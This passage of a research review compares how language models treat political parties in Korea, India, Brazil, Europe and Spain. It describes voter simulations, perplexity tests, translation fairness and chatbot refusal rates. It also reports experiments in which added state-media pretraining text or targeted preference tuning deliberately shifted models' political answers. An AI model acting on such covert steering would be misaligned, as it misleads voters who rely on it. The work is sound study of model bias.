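To measure the effect, Kang ran Qwen3 and EXAONE on five elections with the full prompt and with a plain one that gave only demographic details. On average, 82 percent of simulated moderates voted for the Democratic Party's side under the plain prompt and 59 percent under the full one. The average error in a candidate's or party's vote share fell from 36.8 percentage points under the plain prompt to 7.1 under the full one. But the models picked seven out of ten winners correctly under either prompt.

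Individual results vary widely around the averages. With the plain prompt, Qwen3 assigned 100 percent of moderates to the Democratic Party in the 2020 parliamentary election and 2 percent in the 2024 one. A stable progressive lean would not produce both results. With the full prompt, the share still ranged from 28 percent (EXAONE in 2022) to 95 percent (Qwen3 in 2017).

The corrections also come close to giving the model the answer. A prompt that describes moderates as equally open to both camps will produce a more even split even if the model has learned nothing about Korean voters. The even split is Kang's assumption about swing voters rather than a measurement of how real moderates voted. The first set-up was clearly far too progressive, but the right figure for moderates is unknown and probably differs between elections.

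### Simulated and real votes

The next table compares Qwen3's results under the full prompt with the real results of three presidential elections.

| Election | Candidate | Simulated vote | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Moon Jae-in (Democratic Party) | 71.3% | 41.1% |
| 2017 | Hong Joon-pyo (conservative) | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| 2017 | Ahn Cheol-soo (centrist) | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| 2022 | Yoon Suk Yeol (conservative) | 52.3% | 48.6% |
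| 2022 | Lee Jae-myung (Democratic Party) | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| 2025 | Lee Jae-myung (Democratic Party) | 61.3% | 49.4% |
| 2025 | Kim Moon-soo (conservative) | 38.7% | 41.2% |

Qwen3 predicted all three winners correctly, but its average error in these elections was 7.5 points, about twice that of the final polls. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, it overestimated the conservatives by about 5 points and predicted the wrong winner both times. Most of the models were probably trained on text about some of these elections, so the simulations are not true forecasts.

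EXAONE erred in the opposite direction in 2025. It gave Kim 58.4 percent, 17 points more than Kim won, while Qwen3 gave Lee 12 points too many. Both errors come partly from leaving out a third candidate, Lee Jun-seok, who won 8.3 percent. But both models simulated the same voters choosing between the same two candidates, so the difference between their results must come from the models.

The national totals also concealed regional errors. On average, the four models underestimated the Democratic Party by around 30 points in its stronghold of South Jeolla, and the conservative party by more than 25 points in Daegu, a conservative stronghold. Kang concludes that the apparent conservative bias in parliamentary elections was mostly a failure to reproduce the country's sharp regional divide.

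Kang then tried to correct the results by weighting the simulated voters by orientation, province and model. Across the five elections, the average error fell only from 6.1 points with a simple average of the four models to 5.8 with weighting, and three predicted winners were correct instead of four. Weighting helped more in the 2022 local elections, which Kang had kept out of the fitting. It reduced the error from 2.3 to 1.6 points, though the predicted winner was still wrong.

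### The third candidate who disappeared

The error for Ahn Cheol-soo in 2017 resembles Tisza's absence from the advice in Hungary. Each simulated voter gave a reason, so Kang could check whether the model had considered Ahn. Only 0.7 percent of the reasons from EXAONE mentioned Ahn, but the voters who gave them nearly always chose Ahn. With Qwen3, 10.6 percent of the reasons mentioned Ahn, but those voters usually chose someone else.

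Qwen3's results depended heavily on how the prompt described the election. Kang moved Ahn to the top of the candidate list, described Ahn's promises in as much detail as those of the two leading candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's simulated vote share rose from 0.9 to 18.8 percent, close to the real 21.4 percent. Qwen3 could evidently simulate Ahn voters, but the new prompt changed three things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Kang also wrote the prompt knowing the election result.

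In the simulation of the 2025 election, such a change went too far. When Kang added Lee Jun-seok to the list, Llama gave him 13.8 percent of the vote, EXAONE 25.0 percent and DeepSeek 31.8 percent, while his real share was 8.3 percent. Kang describes this as the same collapse of third candidates, but all three models overestimated Lee's share. Models don't always underestimate small candidates, and how many votes they give them depends heavily on the prompt, which is a reason to be cautious about tests in which researchers write the party descriptions themselves.

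### Party reputations in India

A preprint search found one study that tested models on Indian parties. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the company Enkrypt AI, compares India with the United States. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral which of two sentences was more plausible. The sentences were identical except for the name of a party or leader. For example, one might credit the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) with efficient policies, while the other credited the Indian National Congress. The third Indian party in the study was the Communist Party of India (Marxist).

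One set of 440 questions used ordinary praise and criticism, such as keeping promises or being corrupt. Another 440 used extreme made-up claims, such as ending poverty within one term or rigging a national election. The models answered each question three times, and the researchers varied the order of the names.

In the American questions, models linked the Democrats with 600 positive statements and 43 negative ones, and the Republicans with 48 positive and 580 negative. The Indian questions showed no such divide, as the BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations. Among former prime ministers, models made mostly positive associations with Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the BJP and mostly negative ones with Indira and Rajiv Gandhi of Congress. Associations with Narendra Modi, the current prime minister, were fairly evenly mixed.

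The BJP's result may reflect its role in government more than sympathy or dislike. The party has governed India since 2014, and many of the statements describe things only a national government could do, such as building infrastructure or wrecking the economy. The Marxists have never led the national government, so such statements are less plausible for them, whatever a model's politics. A model trained on more text about the BJP than about the other parties might also pick it more often for both praise and blame.

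Kumar and colleagues report "bias rates" of between 91.6 and 100 percent, but these mostly measure how rarely a model refused to answer. Their formula counts a question as biased if the model chose either of the two names all three times, even if it didn't choose the same name each time. A program that picked names at random would score 100 percent. They also treat an exactly even split between positive and negative choices as a sign of systematic bias, but half the questions were positive and half negative, so any model that answered all of them would produce that split.

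The counts for individual parties are more informative, and the American gap is too large to be an accident. For India, the researchers attribute the milder pattern to the dominance of Western training data. This is possible, and the models agreed with each other somewhat less about Indian parties than about American ones. But Indian parties may instead have less one-sided reputations in English text. All the questions were in English, and they left out regional parties such as the Trinamool Congress and the DMK, which have governed large states. The test has no record of what the parties did or promised, so it cannot show whether a model knows one party better than another.

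### Brazil: a legal ban as the yardstick

Brazil has more recent tests than India, mostly because of a new rule. In March 2026, its Superior Electoral Court banned AI providers from ranking, recommending or prioritizing candidates or parties, even when a user asks them to. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the technology policy institute ITS Rio asked seven chatbots, before and after the ban, who was running, whom to vote for and who would be the best president or governor.

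The average share of answers containing a ranking rose from 66 percent in March to 78 percent in May. Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, having gone from 0 to 100 percent after Meta replaced the underlying model. The average for the other six fell from 77 to 74 percent. The samples were tiny. Each chatbot's figure for May was apparently based on 11 answers, so ChatGPT's rise from 82 to 91 percent was a difference of one answer. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) ("Who is the best candidate?") reports that a later round on the races for governor in all 27 states found rankings in 90 percent of cases.

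These percentages are weak evidence of favouritism, because ITS Rio counted any ranking, including a list of candidates in poll order. Its more relevant finding is that the chatbots rarely named the candidates of three small far-left parties, Unidade Popular, PSTU and PCO, and concentrated on those who were doing well in the polls. That would leave out small parties' candidates whatever their politics, so it doesn't show a lean to the right.

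Other Brazilian work also concerns candidates more than parties:

- Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* ("AI tools suggest candidates and may influence voters' decisions"), describes a study of 18,360 answers from six AI tools.
- The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots first declined to choose and then chose anyway, though they got most facts about the election right.
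- Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* ("AIs don't say whom to vote for, but almost always mention Lula first"), reports that answers naming both President Lula and the right-wing challenger Flávio Bolsonaro put Lula first 98.7 percent of the time.

Caparroz says that this order is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the incumbent and led most first-round polls, which could explain why he comes first. The order is not alphabetical, since that would put Bolsonaro first. None of these tests compared what chatbots said about Brazilian parties with a record of the parties' positions.

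### Countries without an answer key

For the rest of Latin America, the available research covers voters and political identities. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) found that models predicted survey respondents' presidential votes more accurately in the United States than in Chile. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how predictable the two datasets were, and they attribute it to training data centred on the United States. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models Argentine identities, such as Peronist or libertarian, and asked them the same questions in English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5's answers differed reliably between languages under four of the five identities, but not when it had no identity. An English-language test of Argentine politics could therefore give a different result from a Spanish one.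 Attia and Chudziak's results for Japanese and Korean parties may also depend on the language used, since their test was only in English.

A preprint search found no tests of language models on African parties. Such work may exist in local journals or news reports, as it does in Brazil. Without it, there is no good basis for saying whether models know the African National Congress better than its rivals, or which Kenyan or Nigerian parties they would recommend.

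Which countries researchers study depends more on the available reference data than on the number of voters. Attia and Chudziak chose Japan and South Korea because these were the only non-Western Asian democracies for which the Manifesto Project had coded enough elections. India has several times as many voters as those two countries combined, but the project had not coded enough of its elections.

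Other records could fill some of the gaps. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies publishes how its members vote, so researchers could adapt the European tests based on parliamentary motions. This would be harder in India, where parliament passes most bills by voice vote, without recording each member's choice. Voter simulations need only a census, a survey and election results, which many more countries have. But these simulations can't show whether a model describes a party's policies correctly. Someone has to write down what the parties stand for, ideally including the small ones, before researchers can check that.

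## How well models predict the texts of different parties, before and after tuning

Researchers can test a model on parties' manifestos and speeches without asking it questions. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predict the wording of different parties in 37 languages. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models: Google's Gemma 3 4B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. A base model that can't answer a questionnaire reliably can still predict text, so this method allows a direct comparison before and after tuning.

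### From probabilities to perplexity

At every step, a model gives each possible next word a probability. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The negative log-likelihood of a text adds up how improbable its actual words were, measured in bits:

negative log-likelihood = −Σ log₂(probability of each word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a word with 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a word with 1/8 costs 3. Suppose two parties each publish a sentence of four words. If the model gave the words of one sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the total is 8 bits. If it gave the words of the other 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, the total is 12 bits. Perplexity averages the bits over the words and converts them back from logarithms:

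perplexity = 2^(negative log-likelihood / number of words)

The two sentences have perplexities of 2^(8/4) = 4 and 2^(12/4) = 8. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain perplexity as a weighted count of the words that could come next. A model choosing among four equally likely words at every step would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

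This comparison works only if the parties' texts are about equally long. If the 8-bit sentence continued for four more words, each with a probability of 1/2, its total would rise to 12 bits, but its average would fall from 2 bits per word to 1.5. Later words tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context. A party that writes long sentences would therefore seem more predictable than one that writes slogans, regardless of their politics.

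Lerner and Yvon measured bits per character instead of per word for most comparisons between national parties, and the same problem appeared with every model and language. They therefore sampled the texts so that their lengths had a similar spread for every party in a language, and left out parties with fewer than 100 texts. This matching discarded a lot of data, and left only 63 manifesto texts per party in Icelandic and Ukrainian.

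### Five party families in ten languages

The researchers took manifestos from 2018 or later from the Manifesto Project's collection and used them sentence by sentence. The speeches were from national parliaments and dated from 2022 or later. In most languages, the differences between parties were larger than chance would produce. The exceptions were mainly languages with few texts.

To compare countries, Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families by how predictable their manifestos were in each of ten languages, including Danish, Hebrew and Spanish. They scored the rankings with a Borda count, which gave the most predictable family 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0, and averaged the points over the languages. If a model had no consistent order across languages, each family would average about 2.0.

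| Party family | Average points (lowest to highest of the ten models) |
|---|---|
| Social democrats | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservatives | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialists and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberals | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalists and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

A score of 0.4 means a total of only four points across ten languages, so with some models the nationalists came last in at least six of the ten. But predictability does not fall steadily from left to right. Conservatives scored higher than liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats, and with the tuned version of Gemma they also scored slightly higher than the social democrats.

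### Nine parties in Portugal

A Borda count records only the order, so a family that is last by a tiny margin gets the same zero as one far behind. For Portugal, Lerner and Yvon also report the average number of bits per text. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Speeches have higher figures because they are longer.

| Party | Founded | Manifesto, base | Manifesto, tuned | Speeches, base | Speeches, tuned |
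|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists (PCP) | 1921 | 120 | 124 | 539 | 564 |
| Left Bloc (BE, radical left) | 1999 | 125 | 130 | 574 | 600 |
| Livre (green left) | 2014 | 122 | 125 | 598 | 626 |
| Socialists (PS, centre-left) | 1973 | 117 | 121 | 521 | 547 |
| PAN (animal rights, environment) | 2009 | 113 | 119 | 570 | 596 |
| Social Democrats (PSD, centre-right) | 1974 | 126 | 130 | 556 | 581 |
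| Liberal Initiative | 2017 | 127 | 132 | 579 | 605 |
| CDS (conservative) | 1974 | 124 | 128 | 596 | 622 |
| Chega (far right) | 2019 | 141 | 145 | 592 | 619 |

Chega's manifesto was the hardest to predict for all ten models. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed 11 percent more bits for it than for the next hardest manifesto and 25 percent more than for the easiest.

The results for speeches were different. Livre, a green left party, and the CDS, a conservative party, were about as hard to predict as the far-right Chega, and these three took the bottom three places with every model. Livre came last with seven models and Chega with three. The three parties have little in common politically, so a bias against the right would not explain this result. The Communists were among the easiest to predict and came first with four models.

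Lerner and Yvon write that the Left Bloc's and Chega's texts were the least predictable in both collections and the Socialists' the most predictable. Their table supports this for Chega's manifesto and mostly for the Socialists, who had the most predictable speeches with six of the ten models. But PAN's manifesto was at least as predictable as the Socialists' with every model. The Left Bloc's manifesto was often the second least predictable, by a small margin, while its speeches ranked fifth among those of the nine parties with almost every model.

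The amount of text about each party does not explain the order well either. The Socialists, the PSD and the Communists are old parties with predictable speeches, but the CDS is just as old as the PSD, and PAN is small and fairly young. Livre's speeches were the hardest to predict, yet its manifesto was easier to predict than those of several larger parties. If the models knew too little about Livre, both should have been hard to predict. The contrast suggests that speaking style or subject affects how predictable speeches are. Livre won only one seat in the 2022 election, so many of its speeches may reflect the habits of a single member.

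### Predicting speeches and translating them

A model that predicts a party's texts badly might also handle them badly in practical work. Lerner and Yvon tested this with translation, using speeches from the European Parliament. Their earlier study, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), had matched 72,234 sentences from 2009 to 2011 with their official translations, so that each sentence was available in 21 languages. The tuned versions of the five models translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions between these languages.

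The researchers compared the translations with the official text using two automatic measures. sBLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with the official text, while COMET is a trained model that also takes the original sentence into account. The researchers ranked eight political groups in each of the 420 translation directions, giving 7 points to the best translated and 0 to the worst, so a fair average would be 3.5. The table combines these rankings with the perplexities that the 2026 study found for Llama 3.1 70B.

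| Group in the European Parliament | Translation score, sBLEU | Translation score, COMET | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Left | 1.1–1.4 | 0.3–0.9 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Greens and regionalists | 3.4–3.8 | 1.1–1.6 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Social democrats | 4.8–5.2 | 5.2–5.8 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Liberals | 4.7–5.1 | 4.5–5.3 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 4.4–5.2 | 5.8–6.7 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
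| Conservatives (ECR) | 3.0–4.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 2.8–3.3 | 3.4–4.5 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group, many of them far right | 1.5–2.2 | 0.8–2.4 | 21.7 | 25.2 |

The models translated texts from the three large groups of the centre best, and those from the United Left and the members without a group worst. The Greens were near the fair score by sBLEU but close to the bottom by COMET.

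These scores make the differences look larger than they are. When Llama 3.1 70B translated into English, the best-translated group scored 41.6 on sBLEU's scale of 0 to 100 and the worst 39.8. The widest gap between groups in any target language was 3.7 points, for German. The speaker's language matters far more, with translations into English scoring 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

Differences in topic explain some of the gaps between groups, but probably not all of them. Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee attached to each speech as a stand-in for its topic, and the group still had a significant effect in most language pairs. When they controlled for the speech's original language, the effect also held in nearly all pairs as measured by COMET. It was less consistent as measured by sBLEU, and for the smaller Qwen model it was significant in only 179 of 420 pairs.

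The 2026 study then compared each group's perplexity with its translation scores. When the models were given the original sentence, the rank correlation ranged from −0.52 to −0.95, depending on the model and the measure. The less predictable a group's official translations were, the worse its machine translations scored. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because both figures depend on the same official translation. A model that assigns that wording a low probability is unlikely to produce it, and its translation scores lower for using other words.

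Perplexity measured without the original sentence is a more independent but weaker predictor of translation quality, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.88. With only eight groups, a correlation has to be about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant, and only the Qwen models reached that. Some groups clearly don't fit the pattern. Llama predicted the Eurosceptic right almost as well as the two largest groups, but that group's translation scores were middling, while the liberals had fairly high perplexity and good translations. Jurafsky and Martin warn more generally that better perplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a practical task. Lerner and Yvon expect the Portuguese Socialists' speeches to translate better than Chega's, but have not tested this.

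### A correlation of 0.99

Tuning hardly changed which groups were easy to predict. The correlation between the eight groups' perplexities before and after tuning reached 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma. Tuning made all the texts harder to predict, probably because it adapts a model to answering questions rather than predicting ordinary prose. For Qwen3 8B, it raised every group's perplexity by 51 to 56 percent, so the groups' order and the relative distances between them stayed almost the same.

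The gaps can change in size even when the correlation is high. With the base version of Gemma, perplexity was 24 percent higher for members without a group than for the centre-right EPP, and after tuning the difference was 37 percent.

Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models' political unfairness comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly affects it. Their evidence supports this well for what they measured. They compared each tuned model with its base model, which has the same pretraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of tuning better than comparing two companies' chatbots could. The result holds for models from three companies.

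The correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that tuning leaves a model's opinions or recommendations unchanged, because a model can predict a party's language well without favouring its positions. Developers could tune a model to favour a carbon tax, or to refuse voting advice, without much effect on how well it predicts the next word of a speech about milk prices. Lerner and Yvon call it trivial to train a model to give a chosen answer to a question, and they cite research in which tuning in English also shifted models' political leaning in four other languages. Their main test used plain text rather than the question-and-answer format, where tuning has most of its effect.

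How often chatbots recommend a party does not seem to depend on how well models predict its texts. Nationalist manifestos were the hardest to predict, yet chatbots recommended the PVV too often in the Netherlands, and Gemini did the same with the AfD in Germany. GPT-4o was also more accurate about the AfD's positions than about those of the CDU/CSU. These results come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently be accurate about a party's positions without being good at predicting its wording.

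### What makes a party's text hard to predict

The fair scores of 2.0 and 3.5 assume that an impartial model would predict all parties' texts equally well, but there is no strong reason to expect this. A promise to "strengthen cooperation between the relevant authorities" is easy to complete because governments everywhere write that way. A speech full of insults, nicknames and local scandals is harder for any reader to predict. Social democrats and conservatives may write in an official style because they have often been in government. Nationalist parties may use that style less, or write about subjects that other texts rarely cover.

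Researchers could separate the effects of style and training data by training small models on equal amounts of text from each party. If nationalist texts were still the hardest to predict, the texts themselves would be part of the cause. If the gap disappeared, it would more likely come from the mix of texts in the large models' pretraining data. Another test would be to rewrite every party's sentences in the same plain style and measure again how well the models predict them.

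Some of the texts may also have been in the training data, which would lower their perplexity. Lerner and Yvon found little sign of memorisation in the translations, where only 0.2 percent of Qwen3 8B's output matched the official version exactly. In most tests such overlap is an error, but here it could partly explain why models predict some parties' texts better than others. If they predict the Socialists' manifesto better than Chega's because the web contains many more copies of it, then data coverage explains that difference.

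All ten models are openly available and have at most 70 billion weights. The larger Llama showed the same pattern as the smaller one, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove it. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for the much larger models behind the leading chatbots of 2026.

### Looking at the training text itself

The developers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama do not publish their pretraining data, so Lerner and Yvon could not search it for the cause. Ceron and colleagues chose models with open data for their study of left- and right-leaning documents. Besides OLMo 3, they tested Falcon 2 and Pythia, which were trained on different collections. The average correlation between the positions in the training documents and the models' own positions was 0.88. Pythia's correlation was the lowest, at 0.66, and was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

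On each of the eight policy issues, all the collections leaned the same way. The example dialogues used to tune OLMo 3 leaned significantly further than the pretraining text on five issues, including the welfare state and migration, and the preference data did so on three. Because the pretraining and tuning data lean the same way, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the model's lean. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of their publishers, rather than using a model to classify them, and again found more left-leaning text in the three pretraining collections they checked.

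The excess of left-leaning text cannot explain the perplexity results on its own. If it made left-wing parties more predictable, the United Left and the Greens should have been more predictable than the centre-right, but they were less so. Ceron and colleagues' counts also cover only English text and do not separate social democrats from communists. A count by party family in the parties' own languages would be much more comparable with Lerner and Yvon's results.

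Research on state media gives partial evidence about other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, an open collection of web pages for pretraining. Hungary had the seventh-largest number of pages outside English, about 1.5 million, all from outlets the researchers class as state-controlled. This gives some support to Rónay's argument that models had been trained on years of Hungarian government communication, though it doesn't show how much opposition text they had been trained on. State media made up 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages in the collection and well under 1 percent of the English ones.

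Among pages from English-language state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell sharply while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Miyazaki and Hall proposed the same mechanism for Japan's newspapers, though for live search rather than training data.

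Unlike these counts, an experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, shows that pretraining text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state, followed by ordinary tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Random Chinese web pages had a smaller effect. So a political shift caused by pretraining text can survive tuning, at least in an older model that had seen little Chinese before. The experiment concerned one government, not competing parties, and the tuning was not designed to counteract the articles.

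## What tuning, refusal rules and the developer's country change

Adding text in pretraining can change a model's political answers, as the experiment with Chinese state media showed. Developers have more direct control over alignment tuning, because they choose the example dialogues, instruct the raters and decide which questions a chatbot should decline. The best evidence that tuning affects a model's politics comes from comparing models before and after tuning, and from experiments that tune a model towards one side.

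### The same model families before and after tuning

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested four base models and five tuned ones from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families, and two other tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 paraphrased each statement and also rewrote it to express the opposite side's view. The researchers put ten different introductions before each version, such as a request for the model's opinion, and collected three answers from each model every time, for a total of 88,110 answers.

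A smaller language model labelled the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements from each side, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then calculated

lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 60 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent has a net agreement of 0.4 with the left. If it agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 percent, its net agreement with the right is −0.2, and its lean is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A program that agreed with everything would score 0, so the habit of saying yes that distorted the tests with parliamentary motions cannot produce a lean here.

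In all three open families, the tuned models were clearly further left than the base models, which scored around zero. This fits the left lean that Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 3's tuning data. No model was clearly on the right, and larger models leaned about as much as smaller ones. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the left, but GPT-4 was close to the centre, so tuned models don't always end up far to the left.

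The source of the statements also affected the results. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Overall, though, GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey.

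### A base model with no stable answer

The base models' scores around zero may come from unstable answers rather than centrist ones. The base version of the smaller Llama model scored moderately left with one introduction and far to the right with another. Many of the base models' answers were unrelated to the statement or too unclear for the labelling model to classify with confidence, and the researchers excluded the unclear ones. Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a response may not be a good way to test a model that has only learned to continue text.

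Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured how serious this problem is. They gave more than thirty open models, both base and tuned, multiple-choice questions from the European Values Study, which professional survey teams had translated into eight languages. They varied the language, the order of the five possible answers (120 orders), the answer labels (letters or numbers) and the ending of the prompt (three versions). This produced 5,760 versions of each question, and none of the variations should change a person's opinion.

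They then calculated how often each model gave its most common answer. Random choice would give 20 percent. Only seven models exceeded 40 percent on the first ten questions, and all seven were tuned. The most consistent, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 59 percent over 24 questions, or 77 percent if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer. It nearly always took the same side on whether employers should prefer men to women, but its answers split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neutrality on whether work should come before leisure.

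Lerner and Yvon conclude from this study that questionnaires cannot measure the bias of base models. The finding weakens but does not refute the comparison by Faulborn and colleagues. The score would move from zero to the left if tuning moved centrist models to the left, but also if it made inconsistent models consistent and their left lean came from pretraining.

A questionnaire that gives a base model a pattern to continue might help. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) shows a model one person's answers to earlier questions and has it predict the next answer. Large Llama models predicted up to 95 percent of answers correctly, depending on the question. But the base version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 predicted only 48.8 percent correctly, compared with 64.1 percent after tuning. The method also measures how well a model imitates a person, and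 a model that does this well may still lean to one side when it has no earlier answers to go by.

Other methods suggest that some of the lean exists before tuning. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its tuned versions. The 0.99 correlation between party groups' perplexities before and after tuning is further evidence, although it concerns wording rather than opinions. It seems likely that tuning makes a model state a position consistently and can strengthen it, while the direction of the lean often comes at least partly from pretraining.

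### English manifestos, opinions in five languages

An experiment can avoid the problem of testing base models by changing only the tuning. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, began with 15 models that could already follow instructions. They asked the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with the 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues used. Only six models answered consistently enough for further analysis. Most of those leaned left, with few differences between languages, although the German, Spanish and Italian answers supported environmental protection more strongly than the English ones.

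The researchers then tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of two of the six models, Microsoft's Phi 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language manifestos collected by the Manifesto Project. Each example paired a statement with a preferred and a rejected answer. For the left-wing versions, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and this was reversed for the right-wing versions. Every statement appeared twice, with the answer options in a different order, which made 20,000 examples per version.

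The tuned models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger because both models had started on the left. After tuning, Phi 3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. The right-wing version of Llama differed significantly between languages on the welfare state, but its answers had still shifted in every language.

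This is stronger evidence for the alignment-tuning explanation than a comparison of base and tuned models, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed. It also means a company can change what a German voter reads without using any German examples. The English-speaking people who rate answers for an American company might therefore influence its chatbot's politics across Europe. Weeber and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that these workers tend to be young, educated and liberal, but their experiment did not test it.

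The size of the shift is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the tuning examples used the same agree-or-disagree format as the test. When the researchers asked for short opinionated texts, almost all versions of the models still leaned left, including those tuned to the right, though the right-wing versions leaned left the least. Both models were also small, and the five languages are all Western European with plenty of training text. The experiment shows that tuning can change a model's politics across languages, but not how much ordinary tuning has changed the politics of commercial chatbots.

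### Chatbots that will not answer

Refusals are easier to trace to the developer. A base model isn't trained to decline political questions politely and consistently, so a chatbot that does so either learned to in tuning or follows a rule the developer added.

Gemini was an extreme case of refusal before the 2024 European Parliament election. Haman and Školník (2024), in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, gave Gemini and ChatGPT the names of each EU country's parties in the European Parliament every day for more than three weeks. They asked in English for two ratings of each party from 0 to 10, one for whether a voter should choose it and one for its effect on society. Gemini answered 139 of 648 requests, or 21 percent. It usually replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search, even when asked what elections are. The identical wording suggests that the refusals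 came from a filter outside the model.

The filter's strictness varied by country. Gemini rated the parties of Cyprus on 17 of 24 days and those of the Netherlands on 13, but Poland's only once and Spain's never. The requests differed only in the names of the country and its parties, and no obvious political reason explains the pattern.

ChatGPT never refused. In Damião and colleagues' audit of the same election, it did refuse some questions, so its willingness depended on what the user asked. These are its average ratings by group:

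| Group in the European Parliament | Should a voter choose it? (0–10) | Effect on society (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens and regionalists | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Social democrats | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Liberals (Renew) | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| The Left | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Far right (Identity and Democracy) | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Haman and Školník describe a bias towards left-wing and centrist parties, but a left–right scale doesn't fully explain the ranking, because the centre-right scored higher than The Left. The reasons ChatGPT gave suggest that a party's attitude to the European Union matters too. It praised support for European integration and criticised Euroscepticism, which is common at both ends of the Parliament. However, the model may have produced these reasons to suit the scores.

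The averages leave out the 16 percent of cases in which ChatGPT assigned a party to the wrong group. These errors mostly involved small parties and recent changes, so they show a gap in its knowledge, separate from the lean in its ratings. Gemini may have had the same preferences as ChatGPT, but its refusals made them impossible to measure.

### Spain, November 2026

By 2026 the companies' approaches had diverged further. Before Spain's general election of 29 November, researchers from the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and the company Science4Insights asked six AI assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best. They asked each question once in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,464 queries. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), 82.2 percent of the answers contained no recommendation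 and 10.2 percent directly recommended at least one party. The remaining 7.7 percent came close to a recommendation by ranking several options according to the user's priorities.

Grok recommended a party in 40.6 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 14.3 percent, Google's two search tools each in less than 3 percent, and Claude and Gemini each in less than 1 percent. ChatGPT's rate had been above 43 percent when the team first ran the test in January. A new model or a new rule could have caused the drop, but a change in web content about Spanish parties is an unlikely cause.

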